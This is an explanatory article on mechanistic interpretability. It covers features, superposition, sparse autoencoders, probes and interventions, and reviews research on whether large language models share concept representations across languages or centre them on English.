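# Shared concept features across languages, modalities and domains in large models, and whether consent has a common core

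## What a feature is and what it means for a concept to be shared

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In between, it computes thousands of numbers for each token at each layer, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers will represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they represent after training. One question in the field is whether a model uses a single internal representation of a concept across English and Chinese, text and pictures, and hospitals and contracts, or a separate one for each. The answer depends on what counts as a representation and when two representations count as the same.

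### Activations and directions

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A token enters the stack as a list of d numbers, and each layer adds something to the list. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, the list of numbers after that layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the passage. The MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time, transforms the result. Each layer adds to a running total, so information from an early layer can persist until a much later layer uses it.

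A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, and most of the research rests on the idea that concepts are directions in that space. The best-known evidence is older than today's models. In systems that gave every word a fixed list of numbers, the list for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", came out close to the list for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the general form. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, the activation is

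x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The strengths can depend on the text in any way, however complicated; only this last step has to be a plain sum. That is the linear representation hypothesis. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in the model's activations that is active when a particular property or concept is present.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. The same word can express different concepts. Their example is "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the rest of the sentence. The concept of a financial institution, however, should stay much the same from one text to the next. The two meanings of "bank" have little to do with each other, but the senses of a word like "consent" are related (linguists call this polysemy),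 which makes it harder to say whether they are one concept or several.

### More concepts than dimensions

In large language models, it seems rare for one of the d numbers, or "neurons", to stand for a single concept. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d, and a model can use those instead.

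Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

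Superposition can make features interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two yes-or-no features. A positive h means that the first feature is present, a negative h means that the second is, and zero means that neither is. When both are present, they cancel and h is also zero. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of texts, this happens in one text out of 400, and the readout still recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. But the readout has to treat positive and negative values separately. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half of the variance, so a poor result from a linear test does not prove that a feature is missing.

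Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each of them linearly, within a small error. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the layer. Leakage between features complicates the study of shared concepts, because a weak response to a French text along an "English" direction may come only from another feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to it.

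### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition means that going through the neurons one by one will not turn up the features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, its dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, the rewritten activation is

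x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the original activation, x̂ is the copy, b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i fires. The firing strengths come from

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

in which eᵢ is a second direction that detects feature i, cᵢ is a constant that sets how easily it fires, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A feature is therefore either silent or positive. Training adjusts b, dᵢ, eᵢ and cᵢ to make the following loss as small as possible:

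L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a penalty on firing, which keeps the number of active features small; λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of direction i, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions, without changing the copy.

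The three dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token, and the copies rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries could therefore miss concepts represented in the remaining variance, which was up to 35%. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features did not fire on any token in a sample of 10 million.

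The loss does not reward a dictionary for containing the concepts that the model itself uses. Suppose a French text about a bridge produces an activation that is the sum of a "bridge" direction and a "French" direction, which are at right angles and each have length 1 and strength 1. Representing it with two separate features adds a penalty of 2λ to the loss. One combined "bridge in French" feature gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.4λ. The combined feature therefore lowers the loss if the dictionary has room for it, but it is useless for a Spanish text about a bridge. Whether a shared "bridge" feature appears can thus depend on the size of the dictionary and the texts used to train it. Researchers use the term "feature splitting" for cases where a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones.

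### Logit lens, probes and interventions

Other methods don't need a dictionary. At its final step, a transformer multiplies the last activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activation at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the words that the activation favours so far. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, warns against reading too much into the list, because later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked word. The lens can also return only vocabulary items, so whatever an activation represents comes out as words in some language.

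In probing, a researcher chooses a concept, collects texts that have it and texts that lack it, and looks for a direction that separates the two sets of activations. This probe direction can differ from the direction along which the model stores the concept, a distinction that Garg and colleagues draw with the features "cat" and "happy". If a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6), the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The probe (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while (0, 1.67) does the reverse. So a model can store two features in similar directions and still distinguish them perfectly.

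A probe or a dictionary feature shows that information is present in the model. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers intervene by changing the feature while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on bugs in Python, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. As they point out, these observations were evidence about when the feature fired, not about its effects. They then forced the feature to a high value on a correct program, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

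This is good evidence that the feature matters, but it doesn't show that only this feature matters. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal. They note that researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but that other structures inside the model may also represent refusal.

### Three meanings of "shared"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Claims about shared concepts vary in a similar way. "English and French share the concept of consent" can mean that the same feature fires on texts about consent in both languages. It can also mean that the activations for English and French texts about consent lie close together. Or it can mean that the same feature has the same causal role in both languages,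 so that changing it affects the model's English and French output in the same way.

Two activations can share a feature and still have low cosine similarity. For example, a toy layer might have three orthogonal features for consent, English and French. An English text about consent has the activation (1, 3, 0), and its French translation has (1, 0, 3). The consent feature is equally active in both, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1 because the language features are stronger and differ between the two texts.

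Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(consent + English − 3). On the English text it outputs 1, which drops to 0 if the consent feature is deleted. On the French text it outputs 0 with or without the consent feature. If the rest of the model receives only this neuron's output, the consent feature fires in both languages but affects later computation only in English.

Two activations can also be close when no feature fires on both texts. For example, a different layer might have only two features, "consent in English" and "consent in French", whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, as those of "cat" and "happy" did. The English text activates only the first feature and its French translation only the second, so the cosine similarity of the two activations is also 0.8.

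The claim that two languages share a common causal part is the most demanding of the three. It requires the same feature to be active in both languages, and establishing it takes interventions in both. The other two findings can suggest a common causal part but cannot establish one. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels for much the same reason. At the lowest level, some decoder can extract the feature from the activation better than chance. At the highest, an explanation in terms of features predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

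### The overlap score

Much of the evidence on sharing concerns whether the same features fire on two texts. The usual measure is the overlap score, which is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. Suppose 200 features fire on an English passage, 180 on its French translation, and 120 on both. Then 200 + 180 − 120 = 260 features fire on at least one, and the score is 120/260 ≈ 0.46.

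A score of 0.46 can only be interpreted against a baseline, because some features fire on almost any text and others track things unrelated to the concept, such as punctuation or the style of a news report. Suppose 200 features fire on one passage and 180 on another, unrelated passage, with 60 in common. Their score is 60/320 = 0.19. The gap between 0.19 and 0.46 is the evidence of shared meaning. With 200 features on one side and 180 on the other, the score cannot exceed 0.90, even if all 180 are shared.

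*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model. The paraphrases scored 0.39 on average over all layers, and unrelated English and Russian sentences scored 0.13. English sentences and their English paraphrases scored 0.63, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1. The Russian paraphrases scored about halfway between the unrelated sentences and that ceiling.

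The choice of baseline affects how strong a result looks. In a smaller experiment with several Gemma models, Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found an average score of 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets and 0.19 for unrelated sentences in Serbian and English. A cross-language result would look weaker against the first figure than against the second, for reasons unrelated to meaning. The score also depends on length. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, compared translations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jermyn and Gurnee re-examined those results in *Features & In-context learning* and found that the score rises as passages get longer. One explanation they consider is that stray firings, unrelated to the meaning, dominate the score. A baseline therefore also has to match the length of the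 passages. In the English–Russian comparison, Karne kept unrelated sentences to within three words of the originals.

The score also counts features without regard to what they represent, and no baseline corrects for this. In the worked example, suppose that one of the 120 common features is a feature for consent, and that a different dictionary has separate English and French features in its place. The score falls only from 120/260 (0.462) to 119/261 (0.456), although this is the change that matters most for whether consent is shared.

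### One item, many, or many with a common part

A model may represent a concept such as "consent" with one feature, with separate features for each context, or with separate features plus a common part. If there is one feature, it should fire on a surgical form, a contract and a cookie banner, and changing it should change what the model writes about each in a similar way. If the features are separate, medical consent and contractual consent each have their own, and any overlap comes from something else, such as shared legal vocabulary. If there is a common part, each context has its own features plus at least one that is present in all of them.

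There are three main competing views on questions of this kind, though they mostly concern different languages rather than different senses. The first is that models have language-independent features, so the same feature represents a concept in every language. The second is that languages share a space of meanings, but one centred on English. The third is that concepts are fragmented, with features tied to one script, topic or sense.

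All of this assumes that there is a right number of items to count. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives some support for this assumption. It proves that, under certain conditions, there is only one efficient way to break a model's representations down into features, which implies that many features in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one. The paper tests this prediction on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the biggest of which held 131,072. The other 30% had no match in at least one of them. A feature for consent could be in either group.

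## The view that models use language-independent concepts

On this view, a model represents a concept with the same feature in every language it has learned. Its early layers turn words into concepts, its middle layers work with those concepts, and its last layers turn the result back into words in the right language. If this is right, translations of a text should activate many of the same features, mostly in the middle layers, and changing a concept feature should affect the model's French and English in the same way.

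### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

An early piece of evidence, now mainly of historical interest, is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it could still have missed many texts about the bridge. The researchers had trouble measuring this, partly because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept. As what they called a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In all six languages, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

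The feature responded to more than the sound of the English name, because it also fired on the Chinese and Vietnamese sentences, which translate the name instead of spelling out the English words as the Greek sentence does. Still, six sentences are a small sample, and a famous landmark is about the easiest case, because every language has a name for the same object. The check also covered only when the feature fires, not whether the model uses it in those languages.

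### The opposite of "small"

A year later, Lindsey and colleagues studied how such features work together. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark so that the next word had to be the answer.

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This tool is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the MLPs' computation, with sparse features in place of neurons, rather than reconstructing the activation at one layer. This makes it possible to trace how features affect one another across layers. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer, removed those with little influence, and grouped the rest by hand under labels such as "antonym" and "say large". The graph describes a network in which the transcoder replaces the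 MLPs, not Claude itself, so they tested it by changing the same features in Claude.

The three graphs had similar layouts. On the word "small" (or "petit", or "小"), early features represented small size. On the last token, middle-layer features for antonyms changed the model's attention, which helped to activate features for "large". Other features on the last token tracked the language of the document and of the quotation mark. Together with the "large" features, they activated an output feature for the word for "large" in that language. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a computation with an operation (antonym), an operand (small) and a language.

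If these parts are separate, it should be possible to change each one without changing the others. To change the operation, the researchers suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features found with an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". In all three languages, the model then gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. The features for "large" weakened, and the features earlier in the circuit did not change.

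The researchers replaced the size features on "small" with temperature features from an English prompt about "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the early features that identify the prompt's language with those for another language, the model gave the opposite of "small" in that language.

The first two edits are the best evidence in the study for language-independent concepts, because the researchers found the new features with English text and then inserted them into French and Chinese prompts. If Claude had a separate set of synonym features for each language, inserting the English set into a Chinese prompt should have either done nothing useful or changed the answer's language to English.

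The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contained 27 features, and 20 of them were active in all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, so only 10 had a substantial influence on the answer in every language. That count may be slightly low, because it excludes any feature that falls just under the cutoff in one language. But the gap between 20 and 10 suggests that a feature can be active in three languages and matter much more in one of them than in the others. The 20 out of 27 figure is also not an estimate of how many of Claude's features are language-independent, because all 27 came from groups already labelled multilingual.

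The synonym edit also began to work only when the researchers set the synonym features to about four times their strength in the original synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times. This may be because these features capture only part of how Claude represents "synonym", so they had to be made stronger to compensate for the missing part. The threshold was about the same in all three languages, as one would expect if they shared the same mechanism.

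This evidence comes from a few adjectives in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are ones in which it worked. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain how the antonym features redirect attention, which is a crucial step in this circuit. The three languages are not quite equal either, since English acts as the default output.

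### Overlap in whole paragraphs

To see how general the pattern was, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and Claude's French and Chinese translations of them. For each layer and each pair of languages, they compared the overlap score for translations with the score for unrelated paragraphs, counting a feature as active if it fired anywhere in the paragraph. Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, and those in the middle layers were much less so, as the view predicts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025), which trained a series of models on different mixtures of languages, also found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific decoding in the later layers, but it treats this as evidence for a pivot language.

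Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features across languages than a smaller model did. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet. English and French have many word pieces in common, so a model could get some overlap from spelling alone. The overlap with Chinese must have another source, probably shared meaning. Anthropic likewise reports that shared circuitry increases with model scale. In its summary, Anthropic describes "a kind of universal 'language of thought'", but says that Claude "sometimes" uses this shared space.

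Overlap scores rise with passage length, possibly only because of stray firings or features that track things like position in the text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Gurnee also consider the possibility that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more of the passage, and that both languages share this representation.

To decide between the two explanations, they compared the first sentence of each English paragraph with the first sentence of its French version, and the last sentences in the same way. The last sentences had the higher overlap score, even though stray firings should give similar scores in both places, since last sentences are no longer than first sentences on average. When they repeated the test with unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Features for position cannot explain this, because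 they would add overlap to late sentences whether or not the sentences meant the same thing. The results fit the second explanation, in which the active features become more specific to the content as the context grows.

This test covered only English and French, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. But the test answers the most obvious objection to the overlap scores, that they mostly reflect noise.

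### Changing the concept or the language alone

All of these results depend on a dictionary of features, which can split or merge concepts in ways that the model does not. An older experiment avoids this problem by moving whole activations from one prompt to another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas and colleagues (2024) had a model translate single words. In one prompt, it might translate the German word for "lemon" into Italian, and in another, the French word for "book" into Chinese. They copied the activation on the last token of the first prompt, at a chosen layer, over the activation on the last token of the second, and then let the model continue.

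The transplant has four possible results. If the model answers "book" in Chinese, the transplant has changed nothing, and if it answers "lemon" in Italian, the transplant has changed both the language and the concept. "Book" in Italian would mean that only the language had changed, and "lemon" in Chinese would mean that only the concept had. These two mixed answers are the informative ones, because neither should occur if the model stored "lemon in Italian" as a single item.

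Dumas and colleagues ran the German–Italian and French–Chinese version on 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts, and varied the layer. They could change either the concept or the language without changing the other. They also moved the activation into a prompt with no translation task, only repeated words ("king king", "1135 1135"), to see from which layer the model could produce the source concept. The results agreed with those of the main experiment.

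This is strong evidence that the two kinds of information are separable, and it does not rely on anyone's labels for features. But it covers only single words with a clear equivalent in each language. A transplanted activation also contains everything the model has computed on that token, so the experiment cannot show whether "lemon" is one feature or many.

### Grammatical concepts

Languages differ more in their grammar than in whether they have a word for "lemon", so grammar is a harder test of whether models share concepts across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

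For each combination of concept and language, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the middle layer, using sentences with grammatical annotations. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer, using mostly English text. Then they estimated how much each of the autoencoder's features affected each probe and kept the top 32.

The sets of top features for the same concept in different languages had overlap scores of up to 0.5, which means about 21 shared features in sets of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that mark grammatical gender. For comparison, the multilingual features of two different concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average. Masculine gender and singular number overlapped more, at 40.6%, probably because many languages express both in the same ending or pronoun. Llama and Aya gave similar results for most concepts, so a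 model doesn't seem to need training data balanced across languages to develop shared grammar.

The researchers then deleted features to see how much the probes relied on the shared ones. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was in the top set for at least two languages. Removing all of these features lowered the probes' performance on Llama to 61%, which is near chance. Removing just the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. So the probes relied mostly on a fairly small group of features common to many languages.

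However, a probe can rely on features that the model itself does not use, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed features while Llama was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn, say, a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical concepts. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. The researchers had to tune the strength of the changes for each concept and language, and extreme settings sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

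### Other models

In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They looked for neurons whose removal substantially changes a model's output on text in a given language, rather than for particular concepts. They called a neuron shared if this was true in all six languages they tested, which included Thai and Swahili.

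Neurons that mattered for language were rare, often less than 1% of the total. The ratio of shared neurons to language-specific ones rose from one generation of a model to the next and correlated with the models' scores on multilingual tests, at an average of 0.92 within a series. Disabling either kind of neuron seriously impaired the models, while disabling the same number of random neurons had very little effect. The view would predict this trend in improving models. But a neuron that matters in six languages need not represent a concept, since it might do something as basic as tracking where sentences end.

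More recent work on concepts gives a mixed picture. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five small open models solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. Their autoencoders allowed 128 features to fire on each token, and they measured what fraction of the 128 was active in two languages on the same problem:

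| Model | Features active in both languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B and 4B) | from 11–15% in the earliest layers tested to 50–62% in the deepest |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

Gemma's high overlap is weak evidence for language-independent concepts. In the control, it shared about 90% of its features even between different problems, so most of the overlap has nothing to do with the content of the problem. Llama's very low figure is also hard to interpret, because the models wrote a separate solution in each language and the researchers aligned the solutions by counting tokens back from the end. Two tokens at the same distance from the end can easily belong to different steps of the argument, and then even a model with fully shared concepts would have different features active.

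Bogdanov and Huang also swapped the strengths of the shared features between languages while the model ran. If a feature does the same job in Russian and in English, its Russian strength should work in the English solution. As a control, they used strengths from a different problem. With ordinary sparse autoencoders, strengths from the same problem in another language caused less disruption than the control in five of the seven layers they checked. That supports a shared role, but in Qwen3-4B the swaps still changed the most likely next token in 13% to 38% of cases, depending on the layer. The most consistently shared features were also not very conceptual. Many marked the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer.

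Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether the Claude results depend on trained dictionaries. They traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B through the model's own neurons, which proved more useful for this than most researchers had assumed. About 200 neurons accounted almost perfectly for how the model matches a verb to its subject. They also reproduced another Claude result, in which the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas through an internal step for "Texas". Small sets of neurons encoded individual steps, and changing them changed the answer. This shows that circuits with separate, editable steps also occur outside Claude and can be found without transcoders, though the task does not test sharing across languages.

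When a model answers a question correctly in English but fails on it in another language, that does not by itself show that it lacks shared concepts. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traced such failures on multi-step factual questions to a set of attention heads. The facts were present in neurons common to the different languages, but in languages with less training data these heads did not route information correctly to those neurons. Retraining only these heads improved the answers considerably.

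### How sharing develops during training

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found that language models develop shared concepts gradually during training. If the models had these concepts from the start, sharing might be a side effect of their design. The study used copies of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, saved at different stages of training. For 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", the researchers collected English sentences with and without the concept and machine-translated them into the model's other languages. For each concept and language, they then ranked the neurons by how well their activity predicted whether a sentence contained the concept.

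In the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, the neuron rankings for different languages had little in common after 1,000 training steps. By step 400,000, an average pair of languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons, with the overlap concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24. The language itself also became harder to identify from much of the network. Early in training, a probe could identify it well from any layer. By the end, a probe on the first layer was right only 57% of the time, and accuracy also dipped in the middle layers before recovering towards the last.

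The researchers also used these neurons to influence what the model wrote. They set the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish to their typical values for that concept, then let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, the "earthquake" neurons produced Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, the text was still about earthquakes, but most of the output in such tests was now in English, so the neurons were no longer tied to Spanish.

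It's a neat demonstration, though the switch to English also supports the rival view. Only a sixth of the top neurons were shared between languages, and individual neurons may be a poor guide to features that are spread over many of them.

### Why a model would share concepts

Training directly rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for sharing features across languages, and separate English and French features could in principle predict just as well. Researchers offer three main explanations for why models share features anyway: sharing saves capacity, languages and the world have common structure, and communication has needs that all languages must meet.

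Sharing concepts across languages reduces the number of features a model needs. A model with 10,000 concepts and 50 languages would need 500,000 features if every combination had its own, but only 10,050 if it had one feature for each concept and one for each language. Riemenschneider and Frank argue that limited capacity forces models to compress in this way. Consistent with this, BLOOM develops language-specific representations first and shared ones later. Brinkmann and colleagues make a similar argument about parameters. They add that a model trained mostly on English may learn robust abstractions from English and reuse them to learn other languages more easily.

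The main savings from sharing features across languages are probably in the weights that detect and use each feature, and in training examples, rather than in the dimensions needed to store the features. A model that has learned from English text what usually follows a broken promise doesn't have to learn it again from French text. Sharing saves fewer dimensions because, according to Garg and colleagues, the number that is enough to store *m* features grows with the logarithm of *m*, as long as the number of features active at once stays the same. The logarithm of 500,000 is only about 1.4 times that of 10,050, so about fifty times as many features would need only about 40% more dimensions.

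If a shortage of capacity causes models to share features across languages, larger models should share less, but Lindsey and colleagues found that the larger model shared more. This finding may still fit the capacity explanation, because larger models usually learn from more text and may have no more capacity relative to what they have to learn. Settling this would require models that differ only in size.

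The common-structure explanation is that models learn similar concepts because languages describe the same world and often use similar constructions. Unlike the capacity argument, it predicts that two models trained on different languages should also learn similar concepts, even though neither has to fit a second language into its capacity.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, tested this view with short passages that introduce two people, such as Susan and Mary, and then repeat one of the names. If Susan hands over a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They first measured how often each attention head was important in BLOOM, a model trained on both English and Chinese. The pattern for English correlated at 0.72 with the pattern for Chinese, but at only 0.48 with the pattern for an unrelated English task. They then compared GPT-2 small, trained on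 English, with a Chinese-only model of the same design. Both had learned much the same procedure, which detects the repeated name, suppresses attention to it and copies the other name.

Each of the two circuits contained a type of head that the other lacked. The computation also differed where the languages' grammar differs. Unlike Chinese verbs, English verbs change form in the past tense, and a model that knew both languages used extra components for the English forms. We would expect this if models learn the structure of their languages, whether or not their capacity is limited.

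In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) looked for the same convergence in meaning in both models and people. They took three language models, each trained on only one language (English, French or Chinese), and gave each one *The Little Prince* in its own language. The axes of such models are arbitrary, so the researchers used half of the sentences to find a rotation that lined up one model's space with another's, and tested it on the other half. The correlation was higher than in untrained models by 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last. These differences are modest, but they follow the same rise and fall as the overlap within a single multilingual model. They show that the models' spaces are arranged similarly, not that the models share features, since separate models cannot literally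 have a feature in common.

The human part of the study used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to the book in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). For each listener, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a language model's representation of the text. A formula fitted to an English listener also predicted the activity of French and Chinese listeners at the same points in the story. Predictions across languages were slightly weaker than predictions within a language, notably in brain areas that process sound. But both kinds of prediction worked in almost the same brain regions, and the maps of those regions had a correlation of 0.974.

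Zada and colleagues attribute this partly to the shared world and partly to communication. People learn what words mean by using them with others, and communities everywhere have similar needs and many similar social arrangements. Most have some version of the family, for example, so they may converge on a concept of "parent". Speakers then use these concepts in the texts that models learn from.

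The study's materials made agreement easier to find, because it used a single book for young readers and professional translators had worked to preserve the book's meaning. Even so, the match was far from perfect, and when the researchers tried translations into other languages, those whose representations were closest to the listener's own language predicted brain activity best. The shared-world explanation predicts the most sharing for things that every community has to talk about, and less for concepts that depend on local institutions. Contractual consent and consent to data processing are closer to the second kind. Brinkmann and colleagues raise the related concern that when two languages give a concept different connotations, a shared representation may bias how the model handles one of them.

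## The view that the shared space is centred on English

On this view, languages share a space of concepts inside the model, but that space is biased towards whichever language dominated the training text, usually English. A concept should then be closer to its English name than to its French or Chinese one, whereas a fully language-independent concept would be about equally close to all three. English should also have other advantages, such as being the model's default language.

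In the stronger version of this view, the model uses English as a pivot language. It translates a French question into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back. In the weaker version, the model works with concepts that belong to no language but lie nearer to English words than to words in any other language. English words should turn up in the middle layers under either version, so finding them there does not settle which one is right.

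### English words in the middle layers

The best-known evidence comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama-2, an older family of open models. The models' training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, though the Chinese text still came to 2.6 billion tokens. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could use the logit lens to read the probabilities of "花" and "flower" at every layer.

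In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. In layers 41 to 70 the English word dominated, although there was no English in the prompt or the answer. The Chinese word became more probable than the English one only in the last ten layers.

A fill-in-the-blank task gave the same pattern, as did a task in which the model only had to repeat a word, in most languages. Chinese was the exception in the repetition task, where the Chinese word rose alongside the English one or even ahead of it. Vocabulary may explain this. All of the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Where a language has no token for the whole word, an English token may be the nearest complete word available. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation,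 because the Chinese words came second to English in the other two tasks.

### Translating into English or lying nearest to English

Wendler and colleagues argue for the weaker version, although these results look like translation into English. A toy example shows how the lens could return English words without translation. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first represents the meaning "flower", the second distinguishes English from Chinese, and the third holds everything else, such as the context and the language the answer should be in. The model's final matrix scores the word "flower" along (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "花" along (0.6, −0.8, 0).

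A middle-layer activation of (10, 0, 30) then gives "flower" a score of 8 and "花" a score of 6, which makes the English word about seven times as probable. But the activation is neutral on the language coordinate. The English word scores higher only because it has a larger component along the meaning, possibly because the model has seen so much English. A later layer can move the activation to (10, −10, 30), where the scores are 2 and 14, and the model writes "花".

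The third coordinate is the largest in this example, but it has no effect on the lens's output. To see how much of a real activation is like this, Wendler and colleagues calculated its token energy. They took the average squared cosine between the activation and the directions of all the words in the vocabulary, divided it by the average squared cosine among the words themselves, and took the square root. A low value means most of the activation does not affect which word comes next.

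Token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, just as Chinese replaced English. If the model had first chosen an English word and then translated it, token energy would probably have risen similarly in the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works in concepts that are biased towards English.

### Whole sentences and other training mixes

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue more strongly in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages. They had four open models continue sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, the English equivalent had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B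 and 41% in Aya-23-35B. The highest and lowest figures fit the training data, since Gemma-2 is the least multilingual of the four and Aya the most. The middle two fit less well, and Schut and colleagues suggest that model size may also matter.

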